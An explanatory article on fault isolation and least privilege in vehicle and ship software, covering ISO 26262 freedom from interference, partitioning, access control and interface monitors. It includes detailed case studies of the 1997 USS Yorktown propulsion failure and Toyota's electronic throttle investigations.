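# Fault isolation and least privilege between safety-critical and non-critical software in vehicles and ships

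## Critical and non-critical software, and the boundary between them

Modern cars and ships carry both safety-critical and non-critical software. Safety-critical software controls the steering, brakes or engines, and its failure can injure or kill people. Non-critical software plays music, draws maps, logs fuel use or sends reports to the manufacturer or shipping office. Fault isolation is design that keeps a fault in one component from making another fail. Under least privilege, a rule from computer security, each program and user should have only the permissions needed for the task. Engineers apply the two ideas together in the wiring between computers, inside single chips and on operators' consoles, so that a problem in the music player or fuel log does not spread to safety-critical software.

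A car's computers are electronic control units (ECUs), small embedded machines that each control a function such as the engine or the brakes. Most exchange short messages over a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, shared wiring that carries every message to every connected unit. A gateway is a computer that joins two such networks and controls which messages pass between them. Ships similarly mix propulsion and steering control with navigation displays, cargo records and crew internet.

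### Why one vehicle holds both

Safety standards grade components by the harm their failure could do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Software with no safety role is labelled QM (quality management). Brake control is usually rated near the top of this scale, and a music player is usually rated QM. IEC 61508, a more general standard for control systems, has safety integrity levels SIL 1 to SIL 4. The level determines how rigorously the maker must specify, review and test the component.

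The simplest approach would be to run software of each integrity level on a separate machine, and for a long time car makers more or less did so. However, Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) write in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* that limits on size, weight, power and price push designers towards single chips that combine processors, accelerators and devices of different integrity levels.

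Critical and non-critical software would have to exchange data even if they ran on separate machines. After a crash, the door locks must open once the airbags have fired, so the lock controller, otherwise a convenience item, needs a signal from the airbag controller (a link found in real cars). The radio raises its volume with road speed, and a ship's voyage recorder needs the rudder angle. Most of this traffic runs from the critical side to the non-critical side, which is the less worrying direction. Some runs the other way, as when a driver unlocks the car from a phone or a manufacturer updates the engine software over the air.

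Critical and non-critical software therefore cannot be completely separated. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a system of compartments between which no information or control can flow. They add that anyone whose computer provides only isolation might just as well have a private one. In a car built this way, the software that detects a crash could not unlock the doors.

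### Faults, failures and three kinds of interference

A failure occurs when a component stops delivering its service correctly, and a fault is whatever is wrong inside the component that causes the failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues put a third term, error, between the two, for the wrong internal state that a fault produces. Engineers often call both the cause and the wrong state a "fault". The paper also points out that a fault need not lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors vanish before anyone outside the component notices, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. Fault isolation tries to stop the effects of a fault in one component from spreading to others.

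ISO 26262 calls this goal freedom from interference. TASKING's *Corruption of Memory Content*, a guide from a vendor of automotive software tools, gives the standard's definition as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) quotes the definition of a cascading failure as the failure of one element that causes another element of the same system to fail. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, wondered whether this definition was exactly what its drafters intended. Taken literally, it leaves a gap. If a program does its own job correctly but overwrites another program's data, the first program has not failed, so the second program's failure does not count as cascading. Engineers read the rule as covering this case too.

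If a trip logger and a brake controller run on the same computer, the logger can interfere with the controller in three ways: through memory, timing, and the exchange of information.

- Memory: the logger writes one entry too many, past the end of its own table, and the extra bytes land on the number in which the brake controller keeps the wheel speed. The controller then runs correct code on a wrong number.
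- Timing: the logger enters a loop that never ends, and the brake task, which has to run every few milliseconds, gets no processor time. Every value in memory is right and the brakes still do not respond.
- Messages: a broken radio unit elsewhere in the car sends high-priority messages without pause, and the brake controller's own message cannot get onto the wire.

The standard's lists are longer than this, and *Overview of Functional Safety Measures* (AUTOSAR, 2023) repeats them. AUTOSAR is a partnership of car makers and suppliers that publishes a common software platform for ECUs. The list for messages has ten entries, including loss, delay, repetition, wrong order, and a message reaching only some of its receivers. Timing interference can also occur when programs don't touch each other's memory. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026), a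 doctoral thesis on chip design, deals with time-critical programs that slow down because an accelerator is moving its own data over the same on-chip connections.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Designers of critical systems often fit two channels where one would do, and count on the second if the first fails. Suppose a ship has two steering-control channels, either of which can steer alone, and each fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is the product:

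$$P_{\text{both}} = 10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

That is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that strikes both at once. The shared failures need no coincidence, so they enter the sum directly, and only the remaining 99% get multiplied:

$$P_{\text{both}} = 0.01 \times 10^{-4} + (0.99 \times 10^{-4})^2 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-6}$$

The probability is now about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A fleet of a thousand ships under way all year would have about nine total losses of steering a year, instead of one roughly every eleven years.

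The 1% is illustrative, not measured, but the overall result does not depend much on its exact value. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disables all three. Making each channel twice as reliable only halves the total. To make the two terms equal, the designer would have to reduce the shared fraction from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,000. Finding what the channels have in common is therefore far more effective than improving the channels themselves.

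Redundant channels can fail together because they share a power supply, a clock or a cable, or because they run copies of the same program with the same bug. Avižienis and colleagues also mention a burst of electromagnetic radiation. Non-critical software can be a shared cause too, for example when a cargo program floods the one network that both steering channels depend on.

### Why everything counts as critical until someone shows otherwise

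When software of different ASILs runs together, ISO 26262, as AUTOSAR summarizes it, requires the maker either to develop all of it to the highest ASIL present or to ensure that the lower-rated parts cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. A music player that shares unprotected memory with the brake software must therefore be developed to the brake software's ASIL.

Without isolation, any line of the music player's code could overwrite the wheel speed, so the evidence for the brakes is only as good as the evidence for the worst-tested code in the same memory. The maker has to prove isolation because wrongly assuming it goes undetected until the brakes fail, whereas wrongly assuming interference only wastes testing.

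Isolation is hard to prove because it is a negative requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about security in general, where showing that a system prevents all misuse means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. ISO 26262 addresses the problem through dependent failure analysis, which part 9 sets out alongside the criteria for letting elements of different safety levels coexist (ISO, 2018). Engineers go through the design part by part and check whether a failure in one part could cause a failure in another. Analog Devices, a chip maker, describes this work as resource-intensive in *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities*. Makers do it anyway because they would otherwise have to develop non-critical software, such as a music player, to the same safety level as the brakes.

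Sources disagree on which components ISO 26262 requires to be protected from each other. AUTOSAR reads the standard as requiring freedom from interference only between components of different ASILs. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* also counts interference between two components of the same ASIL as a violation, and even interference by a higher-rated component with a lower-rated one. The narrower reading saves work, but it allows one ASIL D function to make another fail, which is no better for the driver than a failure caused by the music player.

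### Separation

Designers enforce the boundary in three ways: separation, access control and interface monitors. Separation removes shared resources, most simply by running critical and non-critical software on different computers and networks. It can also be done within one chip. Texas Instruments' Jacinto processors include a "safety island", a domain with its own voltage, clock, reset and devices, which can continue safety functions when the main part of the chip crashes or hangs. Each separate resource removes one possible cause of both parts failing together.

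When programs share a processor, the operating system can give each group of programs a partition, which is a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices. A hypervisor does the same for whole operating systems. In AUTOSAR's design, the operating system sets up the hardware's memory protection unit with the addresses that the running program may use. If the program tries to write anywhere else, the hardware blocks it and raises an exception, and the operating system shuts down or restarts the partition. The operating system also gives each task a budget of processor time, limits how long the task may lock a shared resource, and enforces a minimum gap between activations. It does not monitor deadlines, because a task may miss its deadline when an unrelated task delays it, and deadline monitoring would not identify the task that caused the delay.

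Partitions isolate software only at the boundaries the designer chose. Two components in the same partition can still overwrite each other, and if one forces a restart, the others in the partition restart too, even if they are working correctly. Programs the designer marks as trusted may run with isolation checks switched off. Partitioning also gives no protection where components must communicate, because necessary messages, such as an airbag message, have to cross the boundary.

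### Access control and least privilege

Access control determines who may use whatever remains shared. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access to be denied by default, with the designer listing what is permitted. If the designer forgets a permission, some function fails and somebody complains. If the designer instead lists what is forbidden, nobody reports a missing entry, because nobody attempts that access in normal use.

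Under least privilege, designers should allow only the exceptions to isolation that each program needs to do its job. The original statement by Saltzer and Schroeder, reproduced in the university course slides *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because only the few programs that held a given privilege can have misused it. In a car, the trip logger may read the engine speed but not write it. The telematics unit, which connects the car to its maker's servers, may send a request to open the doors but has no way to send messages to the brakes.

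According to the same page, every access to every object should be checked, which is difficult on real chips. Cunha and colleagues describe the standard way to bypass this check. A program that cannot access a protected address instructs a direct memory access (DMA) engine, a device that copies data without the processor's help, to copy the data instead. This works because the check is in the processor and the copy doesn't pass through it. A second check at the memory or device being accessed can block the bypass, using a label on each request that identifies its origin. On some chips these labels are too coarse. On NXP's S32G, for example, requests from cores in the same cluster carry the same label, so the check cannot tell the cores apart. A fault in the firmware that sets the permissions can also make all of these protections ineffective.

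A flawless check still settles only who is asking. A component with every right to report the car's speed can report the wrong speed.

### Interface monitors

An interface monitor checks the data crossing the boundary and blocks or replaces anything outside set limits. For example, it might block a command for a large steering angle at motorway speed, or discard a damaged message.

AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection lets the receiver detect damaged, lost and misdirected messages. In its Profile 1, the sender attaches a 4-bit counter and an 8-bit checksum to each message. It computes the checksum over the data, the counter and a 16-bit identity number that is specific to the connection and never transmitted. The receiver recomputes the checksum with the identity number it expects. Damaged data give the wrong checksum, a lost message makes the counter jump, and if no new message arrives, the counter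 stays the same. A misdirected message usually fails the checksum test too, but the 65,536 possible identity numbers share 256 possible checksums, so it has roughly a 1 in 256 chance of passing. A designer can choose identity numbers that never collide, but only 255 are then available.

None of these checks catches a value that the sender computed wrongly but packed correctly. Range limits catch only implausible values. Tighter limits catch more errors, until the monitor starts to block correct commands, such as a hard swerve around a pedestrian. Avižienis and colleagues identify two ways a detector can fail, false alarms and missed failures. Reducing one usually increases the other. The monitor is also safety-critical and must meet the same standard as what it protects.

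### Accidents and attacks

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish silent failures, in which a component produces no output, from erratic failures, such as babbling, and from inconsistent or "Byzantine" failures, in which different receivers get different versions of the output. Silent failures are by far the easiest to handle, because the receiver detects that the message counter has stopped and falls back on a safe value. Much of safety engineering consists of turning other failures into silent ones. For example, the operating system shuts down a misbehaving partition, or the receiver discards a damaged message.

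An intruder who has taken over a component has no reason to silence it and can keep it sending well-formed messages, with the next counter number, a correct checksum and a false value within the limits. A system designed to cope perfectly with silence will still act on these messages. The checksum does not stop the intruder, because it guards against noise and anyone can compute it from a published standard. Anyone who controls the sender's software also knows its identity number. Many computers of the 1970s also had features that prevented mistakes, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned against claiming that such systems provided any security.

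The problems of accidental faults and attacks overlap. An outside attack needs a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external fault cause harm. An intruder can deliberately overwrite the wheel speed through the same unchecked table that let the logger overwrite it by accident, and a memory partition prevents both.

The calculation for the two channels does not apply to attacks, though, because an attack has no hourly failure rate. An intruder who finds a flaw in one channel will try it on the other. If both run the same software, the fraction of failures that affect both channels rises from 1% to nearly 100%, on every vehicle of that model.

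## USS Yorktown, 1997: a database entry that stopped the engines

On 21 September 1997 the US Navy cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion off Cape Charles, Virginia, after a petty officer typed a zero into a database. None of the people who later argued about the incident blamed the engines. Most of the public record comes from the trade paper Government Computer News (GCN), which broke the story in July 1998 with *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water*.

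### A cruiser run from desktop computers

The Yorktown was the test ship for Smart Ship, a Navy programme to run warships with fewer sailors. The programme began in October 1995, when the Chief of Naval Operations ordered a search for ways to save manpower, according to the U.S. Navy's *Smart Ship Impact on LPD 17 Design* (1997). Contractors started fitting a new computer network a year later. GCN's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997) reported that the crew finished the software upgrades early in 1997 and took the ship on a five-month counter-narcotics patrol in the Caribbean.

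The network joined 27 terminals over optical fibre. The terminals ran Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft's operating system for business computers, on ordinary Pentium Pro processors. Sailors used programs on them to steer the ship along a plotted course, monitor the engines, log the condition of machinery, and track fires and floods. According to Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997), a user at any of seven consoles could open any of these programs.

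The ship carried 306 enlisted sailors and 22 officers on the Caribbean patrol, down from 350 and 26. Other counts put the cut anywhere from 10% to 15%, and *Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives the higher figure. According to a U.S. Navy table, new technology removed four watch stations in engineering and thirteen in damage control.

The Yorktown's Standard Monitoring and Control System (SMCS), made by the Canadian company CAE, monitored and controlled the propulsion, fuel, electrical and auxiliary machinery. In GCN's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash*, Roger Baker of CAE described two layers: a user interface and some monitoring code on Windows NT, and control code that CAE had written in 1993 and hardly changed since. CAE would normally have spent about three years on such a project, but it finished this one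 in eight months to meet the ship's deployment date.

Smart Ship also removed a separation that the older cruisers had, which meant that a network failure could now stop the ship. *Operational Impacts of the Aegis Cruiser Smartship System* (Fullerton, Scotchlas and colleagues, 2004) describes the earlier equipment as stand-alone consoles that each handled either propulsion, electric plant, fuel or damage control. The engine controls received their commands from the engine room. Ben Tipps of Litton, the company that built the older equipment, told Rhea (1998, *Smart ship*) that the Yorktown's engine controls received them from the automated system over the fibre network.

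### How the zero spread

The Navy's version comes from a memo that Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, commander of the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships, wrote a month after the incident, and from later interviews with the crew. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. A fuel valve was closed, but SMCS did not show it as closed. Commander Eric Sweigard, the captain, described this fault in GCN's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN*.
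2. A petty officer tried to correct the display by calibrating the valve by hand. He entered a zero in a field of the Remote Data Base Manager, a program within SMCS.
3. The software tried to divide by that zero.
4. The database overflowed, and all the consoles and remote terminals on the network crashed.
5. The ship lost control of its propulsion.

Navy officials said that the division by zero caused the overflow, but their statements to GCN don't explain how. The two are different faults. When a program divides by zero, the processor raises an exception, and the program either handles it or stops. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a buffer than it can hold. Neither fault, on one machine, explains why 27 terminals went down.

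Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer at the fleet's technical support centre in Norfolk, explained the spread to GCN: "There is very little segregation of error when software shares bad data." He said that the computers had failed one after another. Petty Officer Phillip Cramer told GCN that to recover, the crew only had to change the zero to any other number, and everything came back up. His account suggests that the stored zero kept the computers down and that each terminal failed when it used the same entry, because restarting the machines would probably have been enough if a burst of network traffic had caused the crash. This is an inference, but it fits both men's statements.

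GCN's reports don't give the calculation that failed. A common way to calibrate a position sensor shows how a single zero could do it:

$$\text{position} = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{reading when closed}}{\text{span}}$$

The span is the difference between the sensor's readings when the valve is fully open and fully closed. Suppose the sensor reads 4 when the valve is closed and 20 when it is open, so the span is 16. A reading of 12 then means the valve is half open. If a sailor types 0 as the closed reading, the formula gives 12/16, or three-quarters open, which is wrong but harmless to the computer. If he types 0 as the span, the formula divides by zero and has no answer. A sailor who knows the valve is shut and wants the screen to show it could easily enter a zero in either field.

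The zero was a well-formed value from an authorized user, and it could spread without any program writing outside its own memory, so neither a checksum nor a memory protection unit would have stopped it.

### What the witnesses dispute

Fleet officials told GCN that the ship was dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. DiGiorgio said the repair took two days at the pier. Both could be true, since the ship could have regained propulsion within hours and still needed two days of work in port, but the officials denied that the failure lasted as long as he claimed.

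The well-known story that the Yorktown had to be towed home in September 1997 has little support. GCN's first report attributed it to DiGiorgio in a paraphrase, but his own sentence, which GCN later quoted in *Smart Ship inquiry a go*, connects the towing with "similar failures in the past", not with September. Sweigard said that the ship reached Norfolk under its own power, and Captain Richard Rushton, who had commanded it until June 1997, said that it came back on emergency power. Rushton also said that the ship had never needed a tow, which contradicts both DiGiorgio and Ron Redman, a deputy technical director in the Navy's Aegis programme office, who had told GCN that tugs had brought it in several times.

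Giffin and Rushton also count the failures differently. Giffin said the one in September was the only propulsion failure involving the control system since the Navy froze the software on 2 May 1997. Rushton told GCN that buffer overflows had caused two earlier losses of propulsion while he was in command. Both statements can be true if those losses came before the freeze. Rhea reports two losses of power of about 30 minutes each, which Rushton attributed to the way crewmen interpreted the data. These are probably the two losses he described to GCN.

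The most heated dispute was over whether Windows NT was to blame. DiGiorgio blamed it and compared using it on a warship to trusting in luck. Redman said that NT had caused shutdowns on the Yorktown and that political pressure had settled the choice of operating system. He said he would rather have used Unix, an older system with a better record for controlling machinery. Microsoft, CAE, Rushton and Ron Turner, the Navy's deputy chief information officer, all said NT was not at fault. Turner, who was leading an inquiry into the failure, told GCN that it looked like "a basic programming problem".

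Several of these witnesses had reason to defend NT. Microsoft sold it, and the Navy had just ordered that all its new applications run on it. CAE's denial that NT was at fault is more credible, because it left CAE's own program as the most likely cause.

Programmers who wrote to GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) also blamed the application. DiGiorgio had written that a $2.95 calculator returns zero when it divides by zero and keeps working. Brian Markey, who ran a software company, tried three calculators and got an error message from each. He added that NT handles such an exception almost exactly as Unix does, by notifying the program and shutting it down if it takes no action. DiGiorgio's example was wrong, but his complaint still holds, because a calculator that shows an error can still do the next calculation. A reader in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1999) objected that NT had still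 failed to protect the ship from a simple application error.

The evidence favours the programmers. An operating system can keep one program from damaging another on the same machine, and NT may have done this badly on the Yorktown. But an operating system cannot predict that a particular number will crash a program, and it cannot protect 27 terminals that all use that number. Unix would probably have stopped the same program at the same division.

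Navy officials eventually blamed human error. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the petty officer was correcting a display that was wrong, and the software accepted what he typed. In GCN's *It's a smart lesson* (1998), editor Thomas Temin blamed bad software design and argued that designers must protect users from themselves.

In November 1998 Navy officials told GCN that they expected the report from Turner's inquiry that month. A search found no public copy, so the account of the technical cause still relies on Giffin's memo and on what the people involved told reporters.

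### The boundaries that were missing

Unlike production versions of SMCS, the Yorktown's version did not check what a user typed into a data field. Rushton told GCN that the team had deliberately left the safeguards out "until the complete wiring-out was accomplished", meaning until every part of the system was connected. CAE said its newer versions would have stopped the zero from overloading the database.

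Such a check can't simply reject every zero. An engineer told GCN that zero might be the natural way to record a closed valve. In the calibration formula above, the closed reading can be zero but the span cannot, so the check must depend on what each field means. A second check belongs just before the division, because a bad value can also come from a broken sensor or a damaged file.

The ship also carried a maintenance terminal that CAE would not normally have supplied. Baker said it let the crew make adjustments before final commissioning. The Yorktown went to sea with it, so the crew could still make those adjustments while the engines were driving the ship. Baker did not say outright that the petty officer used this terminal, but calibrating a valve is the kind of job it was for. Under least privilege, sailors could have read the calibration values at sea but changed them only in port,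 or only for an engine they had first taken off line.

On the Yorktown, calibrating one valve's display could stop the ship, though this maintenance task would ordinarily be rated less critical than propulsion control. The propulsion controls depended on terminals that depended on the database. CAE's older control code may have been excellent, but its quality didn't help once the layer around it had crashed. The designers could have had each engine controller keep its own copy of the last working settings and use them when the database failed.

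Redman told GCN that the Yorktown had no backup systems. Rushton told GCN that it returned to port on two emergency power units, of a type the Navy used on its FFG-7 frigates. Redman may have been referring to the computers and Rushton to the machinery. If Rushton is right, the ship returned on equipment that the crashed network could not disable.

Rushton defended the omissions as a reasonable risk for a prototype. Commander Craig Madsen, who had commanded the programme's second test ship, USS Rushmore, argued more broadly in *Comment and Discussion*, the letters pages of the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. He wrote that a ship at sea finds and fixes problems faster than a laboratory does, and that the Navy should accept a series of imperfect prototypes on the way to a good system. His argument has some merit, since the September crash exposed a flaw that months of use had not.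 But it is strongest when a prototype can fail without serious harm, and this one controlled the engines. If the team had first run the new software alongside the old consoles, with no control over propulsion, the same zero would have led only to an afternoon of debugging.

### Why the assessments missed it

Several Navy bodies had approved the system before the crash. In March 1997 the Navy's operational test force found no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other ships. The Propulsion Examination Board and the Navy Manpower Analysis Center judged it ready for fleet operations. On 19 September, two days before the crash, Giffin's command reported to the Chief of Naval Operations that the Yorktown had met all its mission requirements. The final report, which the Atlantic Fleet's commander approved on 17 October, did not mention the crash, according to GCN.

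These assessments mostly examined whether a smaller crew could do the ship's work. According to the U.S. Navy's summary, the September report credited Smart Ship with cutting the weekly workload by 9,000 hours, or 30%, and annual running costs by $2.8 million. These results don't show what happens when somebody enters a wrong number. Baker said that the ship had gone to sea without the formal testing and software certification that CAE's products normally receive. In that work, engineers deliberately enter invalid values in every field.

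The assessors also had some warning before the September report called the trial a success. According to Rushton, the ship had already lost propulsion twice to buffer overflows by June 1997. Both times the crew knew the cause and quickly restored the systems, which may be why nobody treated the losses as evidence about the design.

After the crash, the Navy trained its operators to bypass a bad data field and change the value. This shortens the next outage but does not prevent it. Cramer's fix of changing the zero to any number is also risky, because an arbitrary number would restore the consoles but leave a valve wrongly calibrated.

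### Thirty consoles and one bad value

The Navy kept to its plan to fit Smart Ship equipment across the Yorktown's class, and in May 1998 it gave Litton a $138.6 million contract. According to Walsh's *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*, the first installation, on USS Ticonderoga, took 70 weeks instead of nine. The ship completed its sea trials in 2000, 18 months behind schedule, according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2000). In January 2001, the Navy and Litton agreed to curtail the contract. Navy engineers thought 34 full-capability consoles were more than a cruiser needed, so they planned to scale the design down. They also planned to keep the old copper data loop in place of at least one new fibre network. Walsh traces the Navy's doubts back to the Yorktown, but the reasons he reports for ending the work are delay, cost and faulty software.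 Nobody he cites proposed fewer consoles to contain errors.

A few more cruisers received the system anyway. USS Antietam got its version in 2002, and Fullerton and colleagues, three of them naval officers and the first of them the ship's captain, describe it with enthusiasm. Its network has four switches, each linked directly to the other three, and every workstation connects to two of them. Roughly 30 stations around the ship run Windows NT, and any one of them can take full control of the engineering plant. (Moving control between consoles has dangers of its own, as the collision of USS John S. McCain showed in 2017.)

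This arrangement suits a warship because it tolerates physical damage. If a missile or a fire destroys one switch, every station still has a route through another, and if the engine control room floods, a sailor can run the engines from somewhere else. But the arrangement doesn't protect against bad data such as the Yorktown's zero. Suppose a sailor on a ship wired like the Antietam enters the same zero, and the software shares it between stations but cannot handle it. The switches deliver the zero to every station, and the spare routes make delivery more certain. The stations all run the same program on the same number and crash. If one keeps running a little longer and takes over the engines, it already has the zero in its data.

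Some invented figures show the difference. Let each of 30 stations be out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are out at once is

$$0.01^{30} = 10^{-60}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. Now let each station have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody there enters a value that crashes every copy of the program. The chance of losing all the stations in this way during a year is

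$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{30} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. With a single station allowed to change the data, it would be 0.1%. Extra consoles make a total loss through broken hardware almost impossible, and they make a total loss through a bad entry about thirty times as likely, unless the designer limits which consoles may write to the shared data.

Fullerton and colleagues describe built-in hardware tests, spare network paths and a fault-tolerant architecture, but they don't discuss checks on data values. The Antietam may well have had such checks, since Rushton and CAE both said production systems did. Those checks would have protected the ship from the Yorktown's failure, but the four switches would not have. Backup stations could also protect it if they differed in a relevant way, such as by running a different program or by holding back each new calibration value until one station had used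 it safely for several minutes.

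## Toyota's throttle controller: isolation inside one computer

From 2000 to 2010, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Toyota recalled cars for loose floor mats and sticking pedals, while some engineers suspected the software that controls the throttle. The suspected fault was one piece of software damaging another's data on the same processor, unlike the Yorktown failure, in which a bad value spread without any program writing outside its own memory.

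### From the pedal to the throttle

The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In older Camrys a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to this valve. Toyota replaced the linkage with electronics in the 2002 model. In the 2005 Camry the electronic throttle works as follows:

1. Two sensors on the pedal and two on the valve report their positions to the engine control module, one of the car's ECUs.
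2. A program on the module's main processor calculates how far the valve should open and writes the result, the throttle command, to memory.
3. Another program reads the command and drives a motor that turns the valve.
4. A separate monitor chip, with its own software, checks the main processor and can force the throttle back to idle.

The system also has five fail-safe modes, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). If one pedal sensor fails, for example, the software limits the throttle valve to about 18 degrees. If either sensor shows a released pedal, the software cuts the fuel whenever the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm.

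A stuck throttle is dangerous even when the brakes work. Power brakes use vacuum from the engine, and a wide-open throttle supplies almost none, so pumping the brake pedal uses up the stored vacuum. Koopman's *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) cites NHTSA measurements of the force needed to hold a car against a wide-open throttle. The force was 15 to 44 pounds with vacuum and averaged 175 pounds without it.

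### How one task can disable another

The main processor runs 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on it. Some fire the spark plugs, some read sensors, and others control the throttle. According to NASA's software appendix, all the tasks share one large memory space with unrestricted access. Every task can reach 82% of the data objects in the program. NASA contrasted this with designs in which each task has private memory and shares very little, such as those that follow an aviation standard.

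Without such protection, a fault in any task can change the throttle command. Suppose the command is 20, for 20% open, or 00010100 in binary. If a stray write or a burst of radiation flips the second bit from the left, the command becomes 01010100, or 84. The motor program cannot distinguish this value from one produced by a driver pressing hard on the pedal.

Toyota protected some critical values against this by mirroring them. The software stores a second copy with every bit inverted, so 20 is stored alongside 11101011. Before using the value, the program inverts the copy and compares the two. After the bit flip, it would find 84 in one place and 20 in the other, and could switch to a safe value. Mirroring detects damage to one copy, but it doesn't detect a wrong number that a task calculates and stores in the normal way, because both copies agree.

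A stack overflow can also let one task damage another's data. The stack is the area of memory where a processor keeps each function's temporary data until that function finishes, so it grows when functions call other functions. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes, and the operating system's data lay just past its end. A chain of calls that needed more space would overwrite that data.

The operating system keeps a table with one bit for each task, showing whether the task should run. If a bit changes from 1 to 0, the operating system never runs that task again, and engineers call the task dead. The other tasks keep running. If the dead task is the one that calculates the throttle command, the motor program goes on reading the last command and holds the valve where it was, whatever the driver does with the pedal. Mirroring the throttle command would not help, because the old value is undamaged.

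### What NASA found and could not rule out

NASA's software team studied the 2005 Camry's code from April to August 2010, in offices that Toyota controlled. They searched more than 280,000 lines with several automated tools, built models of the throttle functions, and tested these against real hardware. Other engineers examined six cars bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed down or stalled, but none accelerated.

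The study found two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault. One needs two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitate a pressed pedal. NASA found one of these faults in one car's pedal, where a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, had partly short-circuited the two signals. But the second fault would have had to occur with the right resistance and at the right time. NASA expected such faults to leave a trail of error codes in warranty records, and it didn't find one.

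The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the engine otherwise ran normally and the monitor chip detected nothing. NASA found no path in the code that led to this, but the program was hard to check. It had 9,273 shared variables, and NASA estimated that a thorough manual inspection would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said that it had done one, and a small random sample showed no discrepancies. Elsewhere, though, NASA found tasks of different priority updating the same variable without the protection that Toyota's coding rules required.

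NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that owners had reported. It also wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that software this complex is free of errors. The U.S. Department of Transportation was firmer, announcing that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further. Koopman quotes him as saying that "the verdict is in" and that no such cause existed.

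NASA's complaint data give some support to people who doubt an electronic cause. Reports rose with publicity but did not generally rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. This is weak evidence against a rare fault, because NASA put the reporting rate at only about one per 100,000 vehicles a year.

### What the plaintiffs' experts found

In September 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Bookout, and killing her passenger, Schwarz. Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. Dunn (2013) reported in *Toyota's killer firmware* that the court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's estate, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

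The jury heard two software experts for the plaintiffs. Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's source code with a team and had written a report of more than 800 pages. In a statement included in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he said that no earlier jury had heard evidence about Toyota's software. Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did not see the source code and testified about the safety of the design.

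In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, Barr disputed several facts on which NASA had relied. NASA believed that the software mirrored its throttle variables, but Barr found that it did not mirror the throttle command or the operating system's table of tasks. Toyota had told NASA that the processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits. According to Barr and Koopman, the 2005 model had no such hardware.

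The stack could also get much fuller than NASA had known. Toyota had reported a worst case of 41%, but Barr calculated 94%, which leaves 246 free bytes instead of 2,417. He said that Toyota's analysis had missed function calls made through pointers, about 350 library and assembly functions, and the space that the operating system needs when it switches tasks. The 94% excludes recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through others, and adds to the stack each time. Toyota's code used recursion, although safety rules usually forbid it. Barr's figure is a calculated worst case, so it shows that the stack had little margin but doesn't establish that it overflowed in any particular car.

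Barr mainly criticized the task that calculates the throttle command, which he called Task X in court because the code was confidential. All five fail-safes that NASA had described ran inside Task X, as did most of the code that records faults. If Task X stopped running, so did those fail-safes. Koopman explains the general rule using the term "fault containment region", a part of the system that faults cannot enter or leave. A fault can do anything within its region, so it may damage a fail-safe there that is meant to catch it.

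The monitor chip was outside this region, but nobody had examined its software closely. Toyota's engineer Ishii testified that the company did not receive the chip's source code or review its design. Denso, the supplier, kept the code, and NASA did not analyse it either. Barr's team later reviewed it and found that the chip's main defence against a dead Task X was the brake echo check, in which the monitor compares the brake pedal state reported by the main processor with the real state. If the driver presses or releases the brake after Task X has died, the two differ, and about 200 milliseconds later the monitor closes the throttle to idle. If the driver's foot is already on the brake when the task dies, the states match until the driver takes that foot off the pedal completely.

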